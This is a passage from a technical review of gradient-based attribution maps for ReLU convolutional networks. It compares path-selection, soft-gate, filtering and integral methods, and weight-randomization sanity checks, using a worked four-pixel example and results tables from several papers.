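Looking only for positive evidence gave the best insertion score and the worst complementary score. A high insertion score is therefore weaker support for dropping the opposing paths, because the insertion test barely measures what the map loses without them. On ResNet-50, however, the positive-only version scored lower than the full loss on both tests, with 0.58 against 0.61 on insertion and 0.15 against 0.22 on the complementary test.

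In a comparison with 11 other methods on Pascal VOC and ImageNet, the full version averaged 0.42 over both tests, ahead of Grad-CAM at 0.37. On ImageNet with VGG-16, however, it scored 0.41 on insertion, below Grad-CAM at 0.48 and FullGrad at 0.43. Its maps depend on the trained model, since randomizing the last layer's weights produced maps nearly uncorrelated with the originals. Learning the masks takes 200 steps and about 20 seconds per image on a graphics card, far longer than one backward pass.

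### When pruning changes the computation

Another way to select paths is to prune the network, which means removing units and running what remains. Some researchers have used pruning to find the "critical pathway" for one image, the smallest set of units that still gives about the same output. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that this set need not contain the units that produced the original output.

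Removing a unit can turn on another one. Suppose two hidden units have the values a = 3 and b = 5, and two later units compute c = ReLU(a − b) and d = ReLU(b − 2). The output is c + d. In the full network, c is 0 and d is 3, so the output of 3 comes from b through d. If we remove a, c and d stay the same. But if we remove b, c becomes 3, d becomes 0, and the output is still 3. Both pruned networks satisfy the pruning objective equally well, but the second relies on c, which was off in the full network.

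Khakzar and colleagues built a deliberately bad pruning algorithm to show how severe this problem can be. At each step, it removed the active unit with the smallest estimated effect on the output and left inactive units alone. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the units remained. About 69% of the remaining units had been inactive in the full network.

That result shows only that the pruning objective allows such solutions, and existing pruning methods may avoid them. Khakzar and colleagues also tested Distillation Guided Routing, a published method that multiplies each unit by an adjustable gate and pushes as many gates as possible toward zero. When all gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected units had originally been inactive. The selection differed much more from the originally active units when the gates started at random values.

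*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) counts a departure from the original computation as harmful when the output no longer depends on the features that produced it, or when evidence for the class appears without any image content. The pruned network that relies on c meets the first condition for harm, even though its output is correct. Lim and colleagues' selection avoids this problem because it leaves every gate as it was in the full network.

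### Choosing units by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose ranking units by contribution instead. Their simpler score, NeuronMCT, is

|unit's value × derivative of the output with respect to the unit|.

The first score estimates how much the output would change if a unit were set to zero. The second, NeuronIntGrad, applies Integrated Gradients to the units, with zero as the baseline and 50 steps. An inactive unit has the value 0, so both of its scores are 0, and neither method can select it while active units with positive scores remain.

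In the running example, NeuronMCT scores the second A position 6 and the third B position 5. Keeping the top unit selects only the A position, and keeping the top two adds the B position, which lowers the output. NeuronMCT therefore selects the units that affect the output most, whether they raise or lower it, while Lim and colleagues select those that favour one class.

The map, called the pathway gradient, is the gradient through the selected units only. All other units keep their original values as constants. With only A selected, the running example becomes

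y = 2 × (pixel 2 + pixel 3 − 2) − 5,

where −5 is the fixed contribution of B. The formula still gives 1 for the original image, and the pathway gradient is (0, 2, 2, 0). Freezing the other units means that no gate changes and no inactive unit can turn on. However, the map no longer shows how B would respond to a change in the pixels.

Khakzar and colleagues prove that the simplified network is linear in some neighbourhood of the image, because every selected unit has a pre-activation above zero. The proof does not establish how large the neighbourhood is, and a selected unit with a pre-activation of 0.001 may turn off after a tiny change to the image.

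As a first check, they searched for images that gave the highest output when the network could use only the selected units. For a photograph of figs, with 98% of the units removed, the contribution-based selections produced recognisable figs, while most of the pruning-based selections produced something like noise.

The attribution maps were then tested in two ways. One test removes the pixels with the lowest attribution first and measures how much the output changes. The other, remove and retrain (ROAR), removes the pixels with the highest attribution, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Retraining prevents the score from dropping merely because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs. Lower scores are better in every column.

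| Method | Lowest first, ImageNet | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

The plain gradient is the pathway gradient with every unit selected, so the first row shows what selection adds. The improvement is large in all three columns, which is the best evidence for selection among the methods here. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that single pixels are poorly suited to attribution because removing any one of them leaves the object intact, while a hidden unit responds to a whole group of related pixels.

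Grad-CAM does about as well, though, without selecting individual units. Smoothing the pathway gradient improved its scores further, and Khakzar and colleagues think smoothness helps Grad-CAM too. Selection may therefore improve scores partly by making the maps less scattered, and the tests do not separate this effect from better identification of the important features.

### Tracing each pixel forward

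Most of these methods start at the output, but Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, start at a single pixel and follow it forward into every feature map. They take the ReLU and pooling gates from the normal forward pass and can restrict the trace to feature maps important for the classification. For each pixel, the saliency map shows the largest value the trace reaches in any feature map of the chosen layer.

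To trace a pixel forward, they rotate each filter by 180 degrees. This is correct because a pixel's weights, read from left to right, are the filter in reverse. In the running example, filter B is (1, −1), and pixel 3 enters the second position with weight −1 and the third with weight 1.

The next step breaks the path sum. Lyu and colleagues add 1 to every filter weight so that the traced signal grows from layer to layer. For a path with two steps, the product becomes

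(w₁ + 1)(w₂ + 1) = w₁w₂ + w₁ + w₂ + 1,

and only the first term is the path weight. Filter A becomes (2, 2), so the traced values at the second position add up to 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10, although the convolution returns 5. Filter B becomes (2, 0), which erases pixel 3's contribution of −2 to the second B position. The trace also leaves out the biases.

In wide layers, trained weights are usually much smaller than 1 in magnitude, so nearly every step in the trace is close to 1. The result is then close to the pixel's value times the number of open paths from it, and depends on the filters mostly through the gates. This may explain one of the paper's main findings, that the largest pathways tend to cross the feature maps with the strongest responses, because a feature map with many active units also has many open gates.

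The experiments used VGG-16 on images no larger than 48 × 48 pixels. For 12 CIFAR images, Grad-CAM at a middle layer gave the same map every time, while the forward traces marked different regions. Lyu and colleagues judged these maps by eye. They also altered 400 images slightly to make the network misclassify them. The pathways for these images differed clearly from those of real images in the class the network now chose. This suggests that traces could help detect such manipulation, but it does not show that they are accurate attributions.

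### The strongest path and the spread over paths

An algorithm can pick out one path from a very large number without listing them all. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* that backpropagation can replace addition and multiplication with other operations, provided the replacement for multiplication distributes over the replacement for addition. Such a pair of operations, with suitable versions of 0 and 1, forms a semiring.

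Replacing addition with the maximum gives the weight of the strongest path. In the running example, the path weights for pixel 3 are 2 and −2, so their sum is 0 but their maximum is 2. Multiplication distributes over the maximum only for factors that aren't negative. For example, −1 × max(2, 3) is −3, but max(−2, −3) is −2. Using absolute values, a variant that Du and colleagues mention, avoids this problem. One could also store both the largest and smallest products at each unit.

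At low temperatures, the Routing Game comes close to always following the largest contribution at each unit. The resulting path may not be the strongest overall, because a smaller contribution at the first step can lead to larger ones later.

A second semiring measures how evenly the total is spread over the paths. If g is a path weight and Z is the sum of all absolute path weights, the entropy is

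−Σ over paths (|g|/Z) × log(|g|/Z).

The entropy is 0 if one path carries everything and highest if all paths carry equal amounts. Pixel 3 has two paths that carry half each, so its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. Pixel 2 has a single open path, so its entropy is 0. To compute the entropy in one backward pass, each link stores the pair (|w|, |w| log |w|). Pairs are added entry by entry, and multiplying (a, b) by (c, d) gives (ac, ad + bc). The final pair contains Z and the sum of |g| log |g|, which determine the entropy.

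The two measures complement each other. In a network with 10⁵⁶ paths, the strongest path may account for a negligible share of the total, and a high entropy would indicate this.

Earlier work had to list the paths. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) found that the same path consistently carried the most positive attribution from a subject to its verb. According to Du and colleagues, that study covered 40,000 paths in a two-layer network, and a later attempt on a larger model had to use an approximation that could miss the right path.

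Du and colleagues tested their method on transformers for text, not on convolutional networks. In attention, a transformer compares a query from one token with keys from the others. They trained a small transformer to decide whether the first number in a sequence appears again. For this task, the first number's query and the repeated number's key should matter most, and the strongest paths did run mainly through them. In BERT, a larger language model, 76% of the last layer's strongest-path gradient for the subject of a sentence ran through its keys, averaged over 670 sentences.

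The entropy was harder to interpret. Du and colleagues expected models trained on harder tasks to spread the gradient over more paths, but their results clearly contradicted this. As difficulty increased, entropy seemed to fall for tasks with two classes, while for a family of counting tasks it fell and then rose. They could only speculate about why.

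## What is lost when the gates are held fixed

In the running example, pixel 3 contributes 4 through one channel and −4 through the other, so its path sum is 0. But if we set the pixel to 0 and run the network again, the output falls from 1 to −3. The new image is (1, 3, 0, 0), and its pre-activations are 2, 1 and −2 in channel A and −3, 7 and 1 in channel B. The maximum has moved from the second position to the first in A, and from the third to the second in B. The pools return 2 and 7, so y = 2 × 2 − 7 = −3.

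With the old gates, the second A position would hold 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 and the third B position would hold 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, so the new image would still give y = 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The whole drop of 4 therefore comes from the change in gates.

### Two questions about a pixel

Doing the same for each pixel in turn gives a second map to compare with the path sum.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
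| Contribution in the path sum | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the output when the pixel is set to 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The path sum breaks the output into contributions from individual paths, given the gates that this image produced. It also gives the exact effect of any change to the image that flips no gate. It does not show what the output would have been without a particular pixel, because that pixel also helped set the gates.

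The second row equals the contributions through channel A alone, the paths that the selection method of Lim and colleagues keeps in this network. The match is a coincidence, since deleting pixel 3 lowers the A pool by 1 and raises the B pool by 2, and each change reduces the output by 2.

Lowering pixel 3 gradually shows where the fixed-gate description stops working:

- From 2 down to 1.5, the output stays at 1.
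- Between 1.5 and 1, the second B position has the maximum. The slope is 4, and the output falls to −1.
- Below 1, the first A position has the maximum too. The slope is 2, and the output falls to −3.

The output stays continuous when a maximum moves to a different input, because the old and new inputs are equal at that point. Only the slope changes, so the error of the fixed-gate prediction starts at zero and grows as the pixel's value moves further past the flip. The path sum doesn't show that the first flip is only 0.5 away.

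### Classifying with the gates alone

Han and colleagues tested how much of a network's decision can be recovered from its gates alone, in an experiment they call Activation-Pattern-Only Prediction. They ran a trained network on each photograph in the ImageNet validation set and recorded which ReLUs were on and which entry each max pool selected. They then ran the network on an input of all zeros, with the recorded masks in place of the ReLUs and max pools, and checked whether it still chose the right class. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

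VGG16 still classified 57.5% of the images correctly, against 69.8% normally, and ResNet50 classified 56.9% correctly, against 74.4%. Accuracy across eight networks ranged from 48.7% to 61.2%. The test was repeated with an input of all ones and with random noise. In another variant, a unit passed its value on only if its recorded gate was open and its new value was positive.

| Network | Normal | Zeros | Ones | Noise | Zeros, positive values only |
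|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 69.8% | 57.5% | 52.7% | 29.0% | 68.5% |
| ResNet50 | 74.4% | 56.9% | 52.0% | 30.4% | 73.3% |
| ResNet152 | 76.9% | 61.2% | 55.9% | 35.6% | 75.9% |

In the "zeros" column, every pixel path starts at 0 and contributes nothing, so by the path-sum identity the output is the sum over the bias paths that the photograph left open. The biases are the same for every photograph, and only the gates differ. In the running example with the second logit y₂ = B, the real image gives scores of 1 and 5. With an input of zeros and the recorded gates, the scores are −5 and 1, so the second class still scores higher.

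Gradient times input would assign 0 to every pixel in such a run, although the network classifies more than half of the images correctly. The original photograph's pixels influenced the output by setting the gates, and a fixed-gate map leaves out that influence.

There are two reasons to interpret the percentages cautiously. One is that the masks record a lot of information about the photograph. VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, each contributing one bit to the masks, while a 224 × 224 colour image has only 1.2 million bits. The masks also include the gates of the last hidden layer, which may nearly identify the class by themselves. The other reason is that the "zeros" result depends on biases. In that test, a network without biases would return 0 for every class whatever its gates were, and Grabska-Barwińska's retrained ResNet-50 shows that such a network can be almost as accurate as a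 normal one. The runs with ones and with noise are therefore useful checks, and their accuracy is also far above chance.

### Training with fixed gates

*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* studies a related question about training by separating gates from weights, using two networks of the same shape. The first takes the image as input and determines which gates are open. The second has its own weights but uses the first network's gates. The gates are "fixed" when the first network's weights are frozen, though which gates are open still differs from image to image. The second network's weights always start at random and are then trained.

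| Source of the gates | CIFAR-10, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, fixed | 67.1% | 96.0% |
| Separate network, trained at the same time | 77.1% | 98.2% |
| Trained ReLU network, fixed | 79.7% | 97.8% |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 80.3% | 98.1% |

When the gates are taken from a trained network and held fixed, newly trained weights recover almost all of the network's accuracy. Gates taken after 10 passes through the training data gave about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose steadily with gates taken later. The paper concludes that almost all the useful information is in the gates.

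That claim is stronger than the numbers support. Trained weights already reach 67% with gates from an untrained network, where guessing would give 10%. The new weights were also trained on the same labels as the old ones, so the experiment shows that good gates are enough to relearn the task, but not how much the original weights contained. Recovery was also less complete in a network trained with plain gradient descent and without the final average pooling, at 63.1% against 67.0%.

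The paper's method for comparing two images may be its more useful part for attribution. For each image, the method lists every path's pixel value times its gates. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so only paths that are open for both images count. The paper defines this for networks without max pooling, but we can apply it to the running example by including the pooling gates. Removing pixel 3 replaces every path in the sum, so the original and changed images have no open path in common and their similarity is 0.

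### Grid patterns from pooling and strides

Fixed gates also leave a visible mark on the maps, because each max pool passes the signal back to only one entry per block. Strides have a similar effect without any gates. A filter of width 3 with a stride of 2 covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so every odd pixel lies in two patches, except at the ends, and every even pixel lies in one. For a 3 × 3 filter, the number of patches per pixel is 1, 2 or 4, in a pattern that repeats every two pixels. These differences are real features of the path sum, but they depend on where a pixel falls on the grid and not on what the photograph shows.

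In *Saliency strikes back*, max pooling also made the gradient of an untrained ResNet50 more fine-grained, so the pattern comes at least partly from the architecture. The paper's remedy, FORGrad, treats the gradient map as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and removes all waves finer than a cut-off. It picks the cut-off separately for each network and attribution method by maximising the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,280 images. On 1,280 other images, the same score for ResNet50 changed as follows:

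| Method | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |

RISE had the best score in the comparison, 0.41. It hides random regions of the image and reruns the network, so the gates can change. It took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with less than one second for the filtered gradient.

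These gains are on the measure FORGrad was tuned for. A separate fidelity measure hardly changed, going from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient. According to the paper, this is because the measure favours fine-grained maps, even random ones. Stability improved for most methods but got slightly worse for Integrated Gradients.

In the running example, the gradient (0, 2, 0, 2) is an average of 1 plus the alternating pattern (−1, 1, −1, 1), the finest pattern four pixels can hold. Filtering out that pattern leaves (1, 1, 1, 1), and multiplying by the pixels gives (1, 3, 2, 0), a copy of the image. The total is still 6 because this image happens to contain none of the removed pattern, but pixel 1 now gets credit even though no open path starts there.

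In general, a filtered gradient predicts the effect of a small, smooth change to the image exactly as well as the full gradient does. *Saliency strikes back* found the two about equally good at predicting changes in the output. The filtered map omits the effects of single pixels, which people rarely want to know about in a photograph. It is still computed from one set of gates, so it cannot recover the missing 4 at pixel 3.

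### Averaging over gate patterns

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad average the gradient over several images, which lets the gates vary. With suitable images, this can recover the effect of deleting a pixel. For example, as pixel 3 rises from 0 to 2 with the others unchanged, the average slope of the output is (1 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0)/2 = 2. Multiplying this by the pixel's value, 2, gives 4, the full effect of deleting it.

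Integrated Gradients, starting from a black image, gave pixel 3 a value of −1.6. It averages the same kind of slope, but along a route where all the pixels fade in together. An average over gate patterns accounts only for the flips on its own route, so even the sign of the answer depends on which images are chosen. The average also requires one run of the network per image.

### Soft gates in the backward pass

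Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, try to get the benefit of averaging from a single backward pass. They leave the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass they replace each ReLU gate of 0 or 1 with a number in between, for example Φ(z/τ), where z is the unit's pre-activation and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The temperature τ sets how soft the gate is. Each max pool divides its backward signal among all its entries, with the largest share going to the largest entry.

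If z varies around its current value with standard deviation σ when the image changes a little, the gate is open with probability Φ(z/σ). With τ = 0.6, a unit at −0.3 gets a gate of 0.31, and one at −3 gets practically 0. Multiplying such gates along a path gives the probability that the path is open only if the gates vary independently, and gates on the same path often don't. If two gates are each open half of the time, their product is 0.25, but the probability that both are open can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

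In the running example, with τ = 1 and each entry of a pool given a share proportional to exp(value/τ), the gradient changes from (0, 2, 0, 2) to (0.51, 1.68, −0.07, 1.79). Pixel 1 now gets some credit because the first A position was a close second in its pool. Pixel 3 still gets almost none. Soft gates account for nearby changes in both directions around the image's values, and raising pixel 3 has no effect, whereas deleting it is a large change in one direction. Raising the pools' temperature to 2 brings pixel 3 to 0.34, still far from the average slope of 2.

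The soft version's contributions also no longer add up to 1. Even with the bias paths included, they total 0.51. Satkiewicz and colleagues do not aim for an exact sum, and they list the missing treatment of biases as a limitation of their method.

They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images. Infidelity compares the change in output that a map predicts with the change that occurs when the network is rerun, so it is sensitive to gates that flip. Focus measures how much of the map lies on the right class in a mosaic of several images. Faithfulness correlation checks whether altering highly rated patches lowers the score more, and maximum sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. The results for ResNet50 were:

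| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus | Faithfulness correlation | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.241 | 0.952 |
| Soft gates | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.389 | 0.119 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.331 | 0.639 |
| SmoothGrad with soft gates | 8.1 | 0.713 | 0.326 | 0.220 |
| Five steps with soft gates | 5.4 | 0.726 | 0.382 | 0.244 |

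The method in the last row moves the image five times in the direction of the soft gradient, recomputes the gates after each step, and uses the total displacement as the map. Across two convolutional networks and a transformer, replacing the gradient with its counterpart from this family of methods improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons, worsened them in seven, and was inconclusive in the other seven. For the convolutional networks alone, results improved in 33 of 40 comparisons.

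These gains are large for a method that takes about as much compute as one backward pass, and larger than expected from the method's motivation. If soft gates only approximated an average over nearby images, they should score about as well as SmoothGrad, which takes that average directly, but their infidelity is eleven times lower. One difference is that SmoothGrad adds noise to the pixels, while the temperatures act on every layer separately. It remains unclear which part of the procedure produces the gain.

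The new maps did worse on one check, Random Logit, which compares the map for the chosen class with the map for a random other class. A high value means that the two look alike. On ResNet50, the five-step method scored 0.212, while five steps with the ordinary gradient scored 0.002. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that classes share visual features, which the method reuses. Even if they are right, a map that changes less with the class gives less information about why the network scored one class above another.

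### Counting the units that were switched off

Sharing ratios use the values before the ReLU, so they also credit pixels for their contributions to switched-off channels, which a path sum leaves out. They need neither extra images nor a temperature. But the ratios measure how much a pixel contributed to a unit's value, not how much it helped keep the gate closed.

The method also treats the two kinds of gate differently. In their experiment, Han and colleagues recorded the choices of the max pools as well as the ReLU masks, but the sharing ratios give nothing to an entry that a max pool did not select. In the running example, the second B position is on, with a value of 3, and the max pool would select it as soon as pixel 3 dropped below 1.5. Because the max pool did not select this B value, the second position's part of the pooled vector is (3, 0), and its sharing ratio of 0.26 comes entirely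 from channel A. The sharing ratios therefore don't reflect the competition between the B positions, which causes half of the drop after the deletion.

### Integrating over all the affine pieces

Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop most of the usual axioms, including completeness, but keep linearity, which requires the attribution of a sum of two models to be the sum of their attributions. They add a continuity condition, under which two models with nearly the same outputs everywhere must get nearly the same attributions. This condition excludes the plain gradient, because adding a small, rapid oscillation to a model can change its gradient a lot while barely changing its outputs.

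They prove that any method with these two properties is an integral of the model's output over the space of images, with a separate weighting for each pixel. The weighting is called a measure. For a ReLU network and a positive measure, the integral becomes a sum over all the affine pieces:

attribution of pixel j = Σ over pieces P (weight of P × output at the centre of mass of P).

Both the weights and the centres of mass depend on the measure chosen for pixel j. This formula uses every piece to which the measure gives some weight, whereas a path sum uses only the piece that contains the image.

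For pixel 3 of the running example, we could spread the weight evenly over the images in which pixel 3 has a value from 0 to 2 and the others are unchanged. The three pieces have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the outputs at their centres are −2, 0 and 1, so the attribution is −1 + 0 + 0.25 = −0.75. The same calculation for pixel 1 gives 1, because the output stays at 1 however dark the pixel is. The formula averages outputs instead of changes in output, so with this measure a pixel whose deletion doesn't change the output gets a larger value than one whose deletion lowers it by 4.

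The general version of the theorem also allows negative weights. With a weight of 1 on the original image and −1 on the image without pixel j, the attribution for pixel j is the drop in output after deleting it, which gives (0, 6, 4, 0). The framework can therefore be used to answer the question that the path sum could not, along with many others, but the user has to choose the measure. Listing all the affine pieces is infeasible for large images, so Taimeskhanov and Garreau estimate the integral from random samples, which again requires running the network many times.

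The argument for changing approach rests on a theorem about the older axioms. Any complete, linear method that ignores irrelevant inputs and satisfies a continuity condition can differ from gradient times input by at most an amount proportional to the model's largest curvature. This bound is restrictive for a nearly linear model. A ReLU network, however, bends sharply wherever a gate flips. Smoothing the bends allows the theorem to apply, but the curvature grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks. The bound is therefore weakest for networks whose gates flip often, where the difference between a path sum and other attributions matters most.

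## Tests of whether the maps follow the model

Nobody knows the correct map for a photograph, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. They change the network, the image or the way the pixels are coded, and check whether the map responds as it should.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the image, and compared each new map with the original. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned.

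Scrambling the network changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Guided Backpropagation maps, and their products with Grad-CAM maps, did not change however much of the network was scrambled. *When Explanations Lie* found that this was partly due to a bug in the code, which kept these maps identical for the early layers. With that paper's own code, Guided Backpropagation still gave the same map after the last layer was scrambled.

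In the gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps for a photograph of a bird, the outline was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights, but the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. The path sum explains both findings, because randomising the weights changes the path weights but not the pixel values that multiply them.

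Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no connection between the digit's shape and its label.

A two-pixel image shows why Guided Backpropagation behaves this way. Let the pixels be 3 and 1, and let four hidden units have the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two units are on, because only their filters give positive values. If random output weights send them the signals 1 and −1, the plain gradient is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). With the signals reversed it is (0, −2), so the average is zero. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative signal and gives (1, 1) or (1, −1), which average to (1, 0). The average map is brighter where the image is brighter, although the output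 weights are random. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* analysed random networks and likewise concluded that the method partly reconstructs the image.

*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the test in 2026 with 565 photographs. It gave every convolutional and fully connected layer new random weights but kept the trained normalisation layers. The table shows how similar the maps were before and after the weights were replaced. "Ranks" is the correlation between the two maps' pixel ranks by absolute attribution, and "edges" is the correlation between their local edge directions.

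| Method | VGG-16, ranks | VGG-16, edges | ResNet-50, ranks | ResNet-50, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.233 | 0.214 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 |
| Epsilon rule | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.299 | 0.535 | 0.217 | 0.344 |

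### Why the z⁺ rule loses the class

The z⁺ rule multiplies the relevances at each layer by a matrix of nonnegative shares. Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7). Each column lists the shares that one upper unit passes to the two lower units. An explanation of class 1 starts with relevances (1, 0), and an explanation of class 2 starts with (0, 1).

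| Layers passed | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) |
| 4 | (0.433, 0.567) | (0.425, 0.575) |

Each layer multiplies the gap between the classes by 0.3. After 13 layers, the number of convolutional layers in VGG-16, the gap would be less than a millionth of its original size. The product of the matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column, so every starting point leads to the same pattern. In Excitation Backprop's random walk, this means that where a long walk ends hardly depends on where it began.

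*When Explanations Lie* proves this for any sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided that the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Convolutions converge more slowly than fully connected layers because each position receives relevance only from nearby positions. With 1 × 1 filters, which do not mix positions, convergence happens separately at each position.

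The paper measured the effect on 200 ImageNet photographs by starting the backward pass from two random relevance vectors instead of a class and comparing the directions of the results. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The exceptions were the basic rule and DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference image. In VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for a photograph containing both animals.

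Negative shares can prevent convergence. Changing the 0.3 in the matrix to −0.3 gives (−0.15, 0.32) and (−0.24, −0.07) after four layers, which are almost at right angles. But changing the 0.4 to −0.4 as well gives (0.433, −0.567) and (−0.425, 0.575), the same pattern with opposite signs. So it isn't surprising that the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged in the experiments, although it allows negative shares.

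A common remedy is to use the basic rule for the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule for the convolutions. In VGG-16, this made the maps respond to scrambling, but the change was mainly in the brightness of whole regions, and the fine detail within each region changed little. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the remedy didn't stop the convergence.

The rank-one theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation, whose backward ReLU is not a fixed matrix. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) covers both kinds of method under milder assumptions by showing how the backward pass aligns the map with the input. In VGG16, it compared maps started from the most active 10% of units with maps started from the least active 10% of the units that were still on. The two sets of maps differed notably in their alignment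 with the image in the bottom layers.

### Objections to the scrambling test

A map of pure noise does very well on the scrambling test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, show this for the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look. One factor in the index is

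(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + C),

where C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about 0. If each has a variance of 0.05 and C is 0.0009, the factor is about 0.009, which counts as an excellent result. Part of the plain gradient's success may therefore come from its graininess.

Scrambling the upper layers also leaves some parts of a correct map unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no upper layer can make the output depend on it. In the running example, giving the A and B pools the output weights u and v turns gradient times input into (0, 3u, 2u + 4v, 0), so pixels 1 and 4 get 0 for every u and v. Binder and colleagues saw the same effect in VGG-16 when they scrambled everything above layer 12. A lake and a lawn remained irrelevant, and the outline of a fish stayed visible.

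Skip connections preserve even more of the model's output. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one convolution near the top of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their old values because the paths around that convolution were intact. A faithful map should therefore stay similar to the original map.

They also compared the scrambling test with one that covers parts of the photograph with blurred patches and measures how the class probability changes. On the covering test, Guided Backpropagation and several relevance rules clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which is roughly the reverse of the scrambling results. Guided Backpropagation's good score does not show that its maps follow the model, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a map can pass the covering test by outlining that object for every class.

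The results of these tests also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Passing this test shows that a map depends on the training, but not that it distinguishes between two classes in one network, because networks trained on different tasks can also differ in their lower layers.

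These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by similarity score. They do not affect the rank-one result, because the cat and spaniel maps came from the same network with all its weights intact.

### Comparing the paths instead of the maps

Two networks can give similar maps through different paths. *Playing the Network Backward* therefore compares the paths directly. Its games send a random walk from the output back toward the pixels, which gives every path a probability. If P and Q are a path's probabilities in two networks, the Hellinger distance is

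H = √(1 − Σ over paths √(P × Q)).

It is 0 if all the probabilities agree and 1 if the networks share no path. Like the path sum, the sum factorises step by step, so one backward pass computes it without listing the paths.

In the running example, the Stopping Game gives each of the two paths through A a probability of 1/3 and each of the two through B a probability of 1/6. Changing the output to y = A − 2B swaps these probabilities, so the sum is 4 × √(1/18) = 0.943 and H is 0.24.

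In the paper, when a trained network was scrambled, the distance rose at the first scrambled layer and then levelled off near the value for two unrelated random networks. The maps stayed partly similar (see the table of correlations above). Across the 565 photographs, the distance was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps, with correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value.

To judge how large these distances are, one can compare them with distances between two photographs in the same trained network:

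| Comparison | Stopping Game, VGG-16 | Stopping Game, ResNet-50 | Routing Game, VGG-16 | Routing Game, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network, two images of one class | 0.513 | 0.272 | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| One trained network, images of two classes | 0.607 | 0.268 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Two random networks, one image | 0.939 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.973 |

The Stopping Game separates the last row well. The Routing Game can't on VGG-16, where every comparison gives a distance of 1.000, so that distance isn't evidence that scrambling changed anything.

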